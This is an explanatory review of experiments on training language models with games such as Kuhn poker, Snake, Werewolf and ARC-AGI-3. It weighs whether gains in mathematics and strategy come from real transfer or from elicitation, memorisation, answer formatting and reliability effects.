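The starting model matters a great deal. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo-2 models and sometimes harmed them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using snapshots that OLMo-2's developers had published from throughout its pretraining. They compared the version from the end of general pretraining with one trained on 5 billion more tokens, about 0.1 per cent more text, from a selection richer in material such as mathematics. They trained both versions on the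 same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without that instruction, no run got above 23 per cent. The best of 32 runs overstates the typical gain, but the contrast suggests that random rewards raise mathematics scores only when the prompt makes the model do something like mathematics. A poker prompt may not do that, so random rewards might help much less in poker training than in mathematics training.

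Liu and colleagues answer the elicitation argument with their random-opponent run, which they compare to training with random rewards. The comparison is weak, because that run failed when the model could rarely finish a match without an illegal move. Their run against Gemini is better evidence, because the model learned to win and its reasoning scores still didn't rise. However, neither run tested self-play with wins and losses assigned at random. Clipping could also have influenced self-play, since Liu and colleagues set the clipping limit at 20 per cent and trained on each batch twice.

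*Play to Generalize* includes a suitable control, a copy of the model trained on Snake with random moves marked as correct. That copy hardly improved, so a meaningless reward was not enough to produce the gains, at least for Snake.

Liu and colleagues also point to their gains on models outside the Qwen family, but elicitation explains these fairly well. Octothinker, which gained much more from self-play than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a Llama model with additional pretraining on mathematics. Self-play may therefore have had more mathematical ability to bring out, which would explain the larger gain, as in the OLMo experiment. However, Octothinker also had no instruction training, so it had more to learn about giving usable answers. The results on the image models InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision add less variety than the names suggest, because both are built on Qwen language models.

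Elicitation therefore probably accounts for much of the gain in mathematics. The gain is still real, since bringing out an ability by training on poker is a form of transfer. But training on games can't bring out a skill that the model didn't acquire in pretraining, which seems to have limited Hwang and colleagues' chess models.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

If a model's pretraining data included the test problems and their solutions, the model could score well by reproducing solutions it had memorized. Training on games would not add to these memorized solutions, but it might make the model better at using them, for instance by training it to reach an answer instead of writing at length without one.

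Wu and colleagues tested whether models had memorised benchmark problems by giving them the first 60 per cent of each problem. From that text alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 per cent. Neither model completed any problems from a set published in May 2025, after both models were released.

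Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, such as a chain of ten operations on fractions and squares. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. Rewarding the model for getting close to the right number improved it steadily. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which disappeared on the longer problems, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that random rewards had raised the MATH-500 score by helping the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates the same hypothesis by examining the model's layers.

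Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues also used generated problems and still found gains from random rewards. Differences between the two studies may explain why their results differ. Mao and colleagues used different models and trained them on generated versions of grade-school exercises, and many of their runs gained little. With only a few training runs on harder arithmetic, the other study could easily have missed an effect that appears only sometimes.

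If memorisation explained the gains from training on games, those gains should be larger on the tests that Qwen models have memorised. The table shows Wu and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, alongside the gains that Liu and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Test | Problems completed word for word (per cent) | Gain from self-play (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AMC | 33.7 | 19.2 |
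| MATH-500 | 21.2 | 4.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 13.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 7.1 |

The average gain is 11.4 points on the first three tests and about 10 on the last two, so there is little sign that memorisation explains the gain. The comparison is rough because Qwen3 is a newer model (Wu and colleagues report that it has memorised tests in a similar way) and the two groups used AMC sets of different sizes. A model can also benefit from having read a problem even if it can't recite it.

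Tests written after a model's release are safer because the model can't have seen the problems in its original training, but few results on games use them. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, two months after AIME 2025, so it may have seen the problems before its gain of 7.1 points. Two of Liu and colleagues' other models are older than the test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 0.7 to 1.8 per cent and the DeepSeek model from 39.5 to 40.8. Each gain is less than half a problem on a 30-problem test. Earlier exposure to the problems is most likely in Logic-RL, because Xie and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model and tested it on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024, which are older than the model.

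Another way to avoid memorised test problems is to generate new ones. Creus Castanyer et al. and Stojanovski et al. both used Reasoning Gym, which can generate unpublished problems, and both found gains from games. Memorisation of test problems is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gains, but there is hardly any evidence that training on games helps a model solve competition mathematics problems it can't have seen.

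### Unequal prompts and unfinished answers

A test program can credit only the answers it can find. As a simple approximation,

$$\text{score} = \text{share of problems solved} \times \text{share of answers the program can read}.$$

Suppose a base model works out the right answer to 60 of 100 problems but, given only the question, finishes and marks its answer just 70 per cent of the time, so it scores 42. After game training it still solves 60 but marks its answer 98 per cent of the time, so it scores 59. The paper would report a gain of 17 points. If the researchers had put a few worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, it might have marked 95 per cent of its answers and scored 57, and the gain would have been 2 points.

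An unsuitable prompt can cause the same distortion even if both models receive it. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the question came in the official chat format, which they had not learned to use. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it could reach without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that even a prompt unrelated to the task raised the model's MATH-500 score before reinforcement learning by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. If that figure is in percentage points, as in the group's earlier paper, it nearly equals the gain from random rewards.

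Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official or standardised scores for the same starting models. Most of the papers reported too low a score for the starting model. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does with a suitable prompt, sampling temperature and length limit. Game studies that start from base models risk the same error, although none of the seven papers is about games.

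Neither model received worked examples on Liu and colleagues' six mathematics tests, so the trained model could have gained from giving more readable answers. Self-play may also have directly taught it to put its answer in a box, the notation from which mathematics tests are commonly scored. When training went wrong in one of their runs, the model's replies shrank to a boxed move, such as `\boxed{bet}`.

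Liu and colleagues' matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash give some idea of how much the untrained model lost because of unusable replies. The table shows win rates as percentages. The instruction-trained model had no game training.

| Game | Random moves | Base model | Instruction-trained model | Base model after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 24.5 | 17.5 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| Kuhn poker | 31.3 | 21.5 | 48.5 | 53.9 |
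| Simple Negotiation | 8.2 | 15.6 | 46.2 | 33.2 |
| Snake | not tested | 7.8 | 25.2 | 31.6 |
| Pig Dice | not tested | 0.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| Truth and Deception | not tested | 49.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 |

The base model played tic-tac-toe and poker worse than random. It almost never won at Pig Dice, while the instruction-trained model almost always did, so the base model was surely struggling there with the format of its replies. Over the six games, the instruction-trained model had an average win rate of 57.6 per cent, and the game-trained model 59.5 per cent. Ordinary instruction training can evidently produce most of the improvement in play. But it involves much more training than 400 updates on three games, and it teaches reasoning as well as format.

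The run against Gemini is also the main evidence against the idea that the gains come from learning correct formatting, because a model must make valid moves to win. However, the paper's earlier version reported some improvement from that run. The Snake copy with random labels is a clearer test, since its training also rewarded correct formatting.

Longer replies may also have helped in Logic-RL. In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' study, finishing replies on time could explain the entire gain on Reasoning Gym. Format and length probably explain a substantial part of the gain for base models in general. They explain the Snake results less well, because the starting model could already follow instructions.

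### Reliability and new ability

If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, training might raise that to nine out of ten without enabling it to solve anything new. Researchers distinguish the two cases with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

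$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

In practice researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ attempts includes a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A hypothetical test has 100 problems. Before training, a model solves 40 easy problems half the time, 40 hard ones a tenth of the time, and the other 20 never. Its pass@1, the ordinary score, is 20 + 4 = 24 per cent. With 64 attempts, its chance of failing a given hard problem every time is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.001. It therefore almost certainly solves each hard problem at least once, and its pass@64 is 80 per cent. After training, it solves the easy problems 90 per cent of the time and nothing else changes. Its pass@1 rises to 40 per cent, but its pass@64 stays at 80 per cent.

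Training can also reduce pass@64. If the model had stopped using the one method that worked on ten of the hard problems, its pass@1 would still be 39 per cent, but its pass@64 would have fallen to 70 per cent. A rise in pass@64 would suggest that the model can solve problems it could not solve before. The measure works only where lucky guesses are rare. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model guessing at random will almost certainly pick the right answer at least once in 64 attempts.

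Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, summarise the dispute that this measure started. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards raised pass@k for small $k$, but that the base model consistently overtook the trained one for large $k$. Fang Wu and colleagues then argued that standard reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what its base model could already produce. Liang and colleagues, however, reported gains at large $k$ too after training a model on new variations of existing problems.

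Chae and colleagues applied pass@k to self-play using the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model alternates between writing small programming tasks and solving them, and a program checks the solutions. This is like a game in that the model sets its own challenges, though nobody wins or loses. They compared trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters with the models they started from, on programming tests and AIME. The trained models did better than the starting models when given few attempts but worse when given many, though the deficit with many attempts was not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that self-play made the models more reliable without measurably widening the range of problems they could solve. The models' word choices also became more predictable during training, as one would expect if they were concentrating on fewer approaches.

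Chae and colleagues also offer a proof that self-play can't go further. Each update changes the probabilities of answers that the model has produced. An answer with a probability of zero never appears, so training can't make it more likely. But a language model gives every possible answer some probability above zero, so the strict version of the proof rules out nothing. A second version covers extremely unlikely answers and limits the growth of their total probability to a fixed factor per update. Even a factor of 1.05 would allow that probability to grow about 300 million times over 400 updates. The proof also treats each problem separately, whereas a real update changes parameters that the model uses for all problems. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what a model can learn in practice.

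The results of those experiments are now mixed. On Wu and colleagues' generated arithmetic, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above the untrained model's best of 16 attempts, but it didn't do the same for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Berkeley researchers found a small loss on AIME with 1,024 attempts but a large gain on BoxNet, which the untrained model rarely solved. Reinforcement learning seems to add more where the starting model has had little relevant practice, provided it succeeds often enough to learn.

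The evidence for games is limited. In *Play to Generalize*, the starting model solved more mathematics problems than the game-trained one when given enough attempts. *Playing with Fire* reports a large gain on hard logic problems with eight attempts per problem, but that is too few to find the limit of what the base model can solve. Liu and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each AIME and AMC problem, which is enough to estimate pass@k for k up to 32, but they report only the average.

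Greater reliability would still help a lot with planning. If an agent can't recover from mistakes, raising its accuracy on each step from 95 to 99 per cent increases its success rate on a 20-step task from 36 to 82 per cent. Training could therefore more than double an agent's success rate on long tasks without teaching it anything new, if the greater reliability carried over to those tasks.

### The controls a convincing study needs

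A study could separate these explanations by training four copies of one model. The first would play games and earn rewards based on the real results. The second would play the same games, but a coin toss would decide each reward. The third would earn rewards only for valid, finished replies. The fourth would train on mathematics or another subject with the same amount of generated text. If the first copy beat the second and third, it must have learned something from the game results. If it beat the fourth, training on games would have an advantage over training on that subject.

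Each copy needs at least three training runs. Researchers should also look for the best prompt for the untrained model and for each trained copy. They should report pass@k as well as the average score, and how many replies ran out of tokens or contained no readable answer. The tests should include generated problems or problems written after the model's release. Repeating the experiment on a model without Qwen's pretraining would show whether the result is general.

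The table lists the controls in the main results of the studies that compare models on tests outside their training games.

| Study | Comparison with other training | Random or format-only reward | Repeated training runs | pass@k | New or generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mathematics | No | Three | No | AIME 2025, for two older models |
| Feng and colleagues | Only with SPIRAL | No | No | No | No |
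| *Play to Generalize* | Mathematics, by another group | Random | No | Yes | No |
| Tong and colleagues | Mathematics | No | No | No | Only for games |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | No | No | No | No |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Mathematics and code | No | No | Up to three attempts | Reasoning Gym |
| *lmgame-Bench* | Mathematics | No, but two answer formats | No | No | Blocksworld |

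Most of these studies compare training on games with training on mathematics, but only one uses a meaningless reward, and that one trained a model on single Snake moves. Nobody has yet published a self-play experiment with such a reward. Each run would take about a day with Liu and colleagues' set-up.

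## Evidence from large models and laboratories' own training reports

Most of the controlled experiments on game training use models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. *Playing with Fire* used models with up to 120 billion, but it compared ways of presenting Hanabi, not game training with other training. Much larger models now play many games well, but the leading companies don't publish what they train those models on, so outsiders can't trace any of the models' abilities to games. A partial exception is Google DeepMind's report on training a version of its Gemini model in video games.

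### Gemini in unfamiliar video games

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built from Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast but less capable member of the Gemini family. The agent sees the screen of a 3D game, receives an instruction such as "Gather the berries", and writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. DeepMind trained it in ten environments, seven of them commercial games such as Valheim and No Man's Sky. DeepMind first used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on recordings of people playing, mixed with ordinary Gemini pretraining data. It then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the agent for completing tasks and for correctly answering questions about the game.

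DeepMind then tested SIMA 2 in two games left out of its training, Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, had also trained on a range of 3D games, but without a pretrained language model. SIMA 1 completed two of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, and SIMA 2 completed 26. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. The tasks were hard for beginners. People who knew video games but not these two succeeded on about 19 per cent of their first attempts at a sample of the tasks in Minecraft, and 32 per cent in ASKA.

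Gemini models played poorly without game training. Across the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2 per cent of tasks and the stronger Gemini Pro at 7.0 per cent, even after considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 1 had been trained on games but struggled in new ones; for example, it could not recognise a campfire that looked different from those it had seen. SIMA 2 therefore probably needed both its pretraining and its game training. However, DeepMind gives scores for models without game training only in the training environments, so it is unclear how much game training helped in ASKA and Minecraft.

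This is near transfer, because ASKA looks different from the training games but also involves gathering resources, crafting tools, building and fighting. DeepMind also had the agent practise in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates 3D worlds a player can explore. Gemini scored each attempt, and the agent trained on the results. It then did better at most tasks in natural landscapes. Most of these tasks tested navigation, such as walking to a red mushroom. If Gemini also scored the final tests, as seems likely, the agent may have partly learned what Gemini scores highly.

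### What happened to mathematics, code and science

The small models in earlier experiments usually got better at mathematics after game training, but SIMA 2 got worse. The table gives the change as a percentage of the original Gemini model's score.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0 | −8.4 |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5 | −15.4 |
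| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3 | −19.5 |

If the original model had scored 50 per cent on AIME, it would have scored about 37 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 42 per cent after reinforcement learning. *SIMA 2* calls the declines minor. That is fair for a model that had to learn a completely different kind of output, but losing almost a fifth of its science score is substantial. The training mixture also included pretraining data to protect the model's original abilities, so training on gameplay alone would probably have reduced its scores further.

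After reinforcement learning, the stage closest to the game training in other studies, the mathematics score recovered part of its loss, but the programming and science scores fell further. The table gives no margins of error, so these later changes may be partly due to chance.

The falls don't contradict the gains from poker or Snake, because the training was very different. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for long written reasoning that ended in a win. SIMA 2 mostly imitated key presses and mouse movements, and only a small part of its data included reasoning. It also had to act quickly, with as little as three seconds for some tasks. Such training may discourage the long calculations that AIME requires. Playing games is therefore not enough to improve a model's mathematics, and any benefit may depend on whether the training rewards written reasoning.

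### Puzzles in a training mixture

Developers of open models sometimes list the tasks they used for reinforcement learning, which can include logic puzzles. A list doesn't show what the puzzles contributed, because the model also trained on mathematics, code and much else. Measuring their effect requires an ablation, meaning a second training run of the same length without the puzzles. *SynLogic* offers some evidence of this kind from mixed training at a smaller scale.

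The output of a closed model sometimes gives indirect evidence of what the model was trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, found such evidence while testing Google's Gemini 3. The first two ARC-AGI tests use puzzles made of coloured grids. A program sends each grid to the model as numbers, with a prompt that doesn't include the test's name or its colour code. Gemini 3 still used the correct code in its reasoning, where it identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

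The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) concludes that ARC data was well represented in Gemini 3's training. The evidence supports this but doesn't show how the data got there. ARC's colour code appears in public files and discussions, so Gemini 3 could have learned it in pretraining, without reinforcement learning on the puzzles.

The foundation suspects that leading models did practise, deliberately or not. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles of the same type, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the successful reasoning. Millions of these puzzles would cover the possible tasks so densely that few in the private test would be unfamiliar. Some developers openly train this way. NVIDIA's team, for example, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on computer-generated puzzles and won the foundation's 2025 competition, solving 24 per cent of the private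 tasks.

### From general training to unfamiliar games

If skills can transfer from games to other subjects, they may also transfer in the other direction. ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's third test, measures how well general models play games they have not seen. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that the games were novel, they asked whether one program could solve two of them and be less than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

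The score compares the number of actions a model takes on a level, $a$, with the number a typical successful person takes, $h$:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A cap limits the credit for unusually fast play, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Suppose a model finishes the first level in as many actions as a person, takes twice as many on the second and then gets stuck. It earns full credit for the first level and a quarter of the credit for the second, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/15, or 10 per cent.

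When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model that finished only the first level of every game, at a human pace, would have scored 6.7 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September on the standard test set-up (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). All these scores come from a set of 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private.

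The standard set-up changed slightly between tests. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to carry notes between turns. The foundation did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. But the new prompt can't explain much of the rise, since Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5 per cent with it.

### How much depends on memory and presentation

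Changes to the test can matter as much as changes to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent. The standard set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When the researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent without any further training, and with a sixth of the text.

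Astra's score rose in the same way, from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, when ARC Prize used a set-up with OpenAI's memory features. On the standard set-up, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on the reasoning setting, while with the memory features it was at least 96.7 per cent at every setting.

Some of the early failures on ARC-AGI-3 also seem to have come from trouble reading the grids, not from an inability to discover rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text, replacing the grids with short strings of characters. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although it had scored 0.40 per cent on the private games. The comparison is imperfect because the public games are easier than the private ones and the text versions could not reproduce the spatial part of every puzzle. Models trained on Sokoban and Hanabi were similarly sensitive to how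 a game was presented.

A very low score on a new game is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks strategy. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent may reflect better note-taking and grid reading as well as better exploration and planning.

### Did the models train on similar games?

Astra's success shows that a general model can learn an unfamiliar game with hidden rules by playing it. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to continue needing fewer actions than models even once models could finish the games.

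The cause of Astra's score is much harder to identify. The score would be strong evidence of transfer from general training to games if Astra had never practised on such games, but if it had practised on thousands of similar ones, the score would mostly show transfer from one set of games to another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is consistent with either explanation. The foundation's official ranking is meant for systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but the foundation can't inspect a closed model's training data.

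While playing, Astra kept notes in a compact code of its own, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle fights and moving guards. These methods resemble software engineering, so training in code and mathematics may have contributed a good deal to its play. But a model that practised on many grid games might have learned the same methods because they work.

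The private games differ from the public ones by design, which limits what a developer could gain from copying the public ones. Training on similar games does help somewhat, as Ning and colleagues found with their hidden-rule puzzles. Revealing the rules of eight unfamiliar games helped the game-trained models much more than the untrained one. Practice had apparently made the trained models better at turning a known rule into a plan. That skill would also be useful in ARC-AGI-3 once a model had worked out the rules.

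General models have also beaten commercial games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed from screen images and won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The second game came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model can't have memorised it, but its training data probably included a great deal about the original Slay the Spire. These results are much better than Gemini Pro's 7.0 per cent in DeepMind's 3D games a year earlier, though fast action with a keyboard and mouse is a different problem from a turn-based card game.

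### Models playing one another

Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with the data-science platform Kaggle, has general models compete against each other. It began with chess, and the models received only text, with no tools and no program to screen out illegal moves. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition, Chessdom reported, but a short knockout tournament is a noisy measure, so the official ranking uses more matches. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, although the organisers later said the chess ranking was based on at least 40.

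The Arena later added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players with hidden roles argue about whom to vote out. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes the models noticing when a player's votes contradicted their public claims, and using this to win over teammates. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that the same two models led every ranking on the platform.

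Werewolf resembles strategy among people more than ARC-AGI-3 does, because the other players have their own aims and may lie. But every opponent is another language model, so first place doesn't show how well a model would do against people. Pretraining data also contains many chess games and plenty of advice on poker and Werewolf, so these games aren't new to the models.

The rankings also can't show that training on games made the models more capable in general. A model that leads in chess, poker and Werewolf may be stronger overall, like the models that did well at both Sokoban and mathematics in *lmgame-Bench*. Google could have trained Gemini on any of these games without saying so.

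## What the evidence implies for learning strategy indirectly

If strategic skill carried over from games, developers could train it without ever scoring a real strategic decision. The argument runs as follows:

1. Strategy in business or politics is hard to train directly, because results come slowly and rarely and are hard to score.
2. Games score strategy cheaply.
3. Training on games makes a language model play them better.
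4. The skill carries over to strategy outside games.
5. The lack of a way to score real strategy therefore need not hold back a model's strategic competence.

The case for training on games depends on whether the skill carries over to other tasks. The claims about slow results, easily obtained scores and better play are largely correct, but they would hold even if a model learned nothing from games that it could use elsewhere.

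### Slow results and cheap scores

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained an instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B on Werewolf and two similar party games. Their main run had 180 updates, each using 36 starting positions played eight times, for a total of about 52,000 games. The same training on one-year supply contracts would take about 52,000 contract-years, and although a company could negotiate many contracts at once, it would lose money on every bad one.

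Some real-world strategic decisions do produce a score that can be used for training. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) suggests rewarding agents with signals from the world, such as profit, sales or exam results. Hua and colleagues could calculate the payoff of every negotiation they trained on. Profit, however, arrives late and depends on much more than the decision being scored. Poker results are noisy too, but a model can play thousands of matches overnight to average out the noise.

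Scores that are easy to compute may also teach less than one would hope. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on wins and losses didn't reliably learn to work out hidden roles. They describe the final result as a sparse and noisy signal, and got better play by adding rewards for reading other players and influencing them. However, He and colleagues got large gains from wins and losses. Their model may have had an easier start, because it first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. They also played each starting position eight times, which removes some of the luck of the deal.

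A game's score also depends on the opponent. When the model trained by He and colleagues played the side with something to hide, such as the werewolves, reinforcement learning raised its win rate against Gemma-3-27B, its training opponent, from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which it did not face in training, it won 37.5 per cent of games both before and after, so it had apparently learned to fool Gemma in particular.

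Models almost certainly get better at the games they train on. The model trained by He and colleagues won 33 per cent of its training games at the start and 81 per cent at the end. But Hwang and colleagues' chess models stopped improving at a low level, and chess has far more strategy to learn than tic-tac-toe.

### From Werewolf to other hidden-role games

He and colleagues tested their model on three games left out of its training: Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. As in the training games, players talk and one side tries to identify the other. The table gives percentage win rates against Gemma-3-27B.

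| Version of the model | Training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| After imitating winning play | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| Main run, 180 updates | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| Main run, 240 updates | 85.6 | 44.7 |
| Repeat of the main run, 180 updates | 81.4 | 38.1 |
| Ten runs with lighter training, average | 75.0 | 45.8 |

In the main run, reinforcement learning raised the score on the new games by 15 points, but further training lowered it by 10 while play on the training games kept improving. The repeat run ended slightly below the untrained model. He and colleagues report the version with 180 updates because it did best on the new games, so its score of 54.4 is probably too high. They did not select results this way for the ten lighter runs, which gained an average of 6 points over imitation.

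Better formatting can't explain this gain, because invalid actions in the new games rose from 0.6 per cent after imitation to 5.9 per cent after 180 updates. The model seems to have learned teamwork. Villagers in Werewolf voted unanimously in 64 per cent of rounds, up from 35, and in Spyfall the share of speeches that cited specific evidence rose from 1 to 21 per cent. Some of the teamwork was crude, though, as 43 per cent of the model's speeches after 180 updates nearly copied an earlier one.

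The benefit didn't extend much further. He and colleagues also rated models of three sizes on 17 social games. Overall ratings rose at every size, but the gains came from hidden-role games, a category that includes the training games, and at two sizes also from bargaining games. Ratings didn't change significantly for bluffing, social strategy, or normal-form games, in which players choose simultaneously and a table gives the payoffs. The bluffing result is surprising because a werewolf has to bluff constantly.

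These experiments also cast some doubt on Liu and colleagues' view that transfer needs an opponent that keeps improving. When He and colleagues tried self-play, it reached 42.8 per cent on the new games and later collapsed, while training one player against a fixed, stronger opponent did better. However, Liu and colleagues judged training against fixed opponents by scores on reasoning tests, whereas He and colleagues measured play in other games.

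The decline after 180 updates is a problem for the whole argument. Anyone who trains a model on games to improve its real strategy needs some measure of real strategy to decide which games to use and when to stop. He and colleagues used 360 games to test each version of their model on unfamiliar games. Without those tests, they would have seen only the rising scores on the training games and kept going. So training on games doesn't remove the scoring problem, though it reduces the number of scored results needed from tens of thousands to hundreds.

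### Twelve decisions in Kuhn poker

Liu and colleagues obtained large gains in mathematics from games with almost no strategic depth. Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw between careful players. Kuhn poker, which produced nearly all of the improvement by itself, is simple enough to solve with pen and paper. Each player holds one of three cards and can face two situations with each card, so a complete strategy for both players is a list of twelve probabilities. Four of them are obvious, because a player facing a bet should always call with the King and fold with the Jack.

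Bluffing takes more thought. Suppose the first player has the Jack. Checking loses one chip, since the Jack loses any comparison of cards and should fold to a bet. Betting works only if the opponent has the Queen and folds. The opponent is equally likely to have the King, and will then call, or the Queen, and will then call with some probability $q$. A call costs the bluffer two chips and a fold wins one, so the average result of the bluff is

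$$\tfrac12(-2) + \tfrac12\left[\,q(-2) + (1-q)(1)\,\right] = -1 + \tfrac12(1 - 3q).$$

This equals −1, the result of checking, when $q$ is one third. Bluffing does better than checking if the opponent calls with the Queen less often than that, and worse if the opponent calls more often. In the game's solution, an opponent holding the Queen therefore calls one bet in three.

A model that had mastered Kuhn poker would know roughly a dozen strategic facts about the game, none of which helps with algebra. The method of finding them is more useful. It consists of listing the possible cases, working out the result of each and weighting the results by probability. Training on the game therefore probably improved the model's mathematics by teaching it this habit of reasoning, rather than strategic knowledge.

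Other results support this reading. Mathematics scores fell sharply when Liu and colleagues' model played without writing out its reasoning. Mathematics scores also rose after training on single Snake moves and on logic puzzles, neither of which requires outwitting an opponent over a whole game. Models that had already learned to reason step by step gained little from self-play.

A habit of listing cases could still help a negotiator, who has to consider how the other side might respond to an offer. But mathematics training also teaches this habit, and a model trained to reason already has it. A game would make such a model a better strategist only if it taught the model something about strategy itself. The gains in mathematics don't show whether that has happened.

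A model can learn more from a richer game. Silver and Sutton cite an argument that even one simple goal, pursued in a complex environment, can require a wide variety of skills. Winning at Werewolf takes memory, persuasion and judgement about who is lying, while a winning strategy for Kuhn poker can be written as twelve numbers. If richer games do teach strategy, training on them should improve negotiation more than algebra, and it should still help models that already reason well. The bargaining gains that He and colleagues found are slight evidence for this.

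Richer games are also harder to learn from. A win at Werewolf depends on teammates, luck and many speeches, so it is weak evidence about which speeches helped.

### What real strategy adds

Poker and tic-tac-toe lack three difficulties of negotiating a long supply contract, and other experiments on games have included only some of them. First, the buyer has to decide whether a low price matters more than a supplier who will still deliver during a shortage. Second, the supplier may make a counter-offer, but may also sign with a competitor or go to court. Third, it may take years to find out whether the contract was a good one.

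| Real strategy | Poker and tic-tac-toe | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody states all the rules | The prompt states them | Puzzle games with hidden rules, including ARC-AGI-3 |
| Somebody has to choose the goal | The program defines a win | None |
| Results can take years | A match ends after a few turns | Games lasting hundreds of replies |
| Other parties can do things nobody listed | The program accepts a few legal moves | Werewolf, with free speech but fixed votes |

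Choosing a goal is the hardest of these to add, because a reward has to be based on a goal that is already chosen. A game can reward a model for reaching that goal, but not for recognizing that a different goal would have been better. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, people still choose the goal. A user might ask to get fitter, and the system would turn that into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the reward if the user was dissatisfied.

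### Experience, language games and accountants

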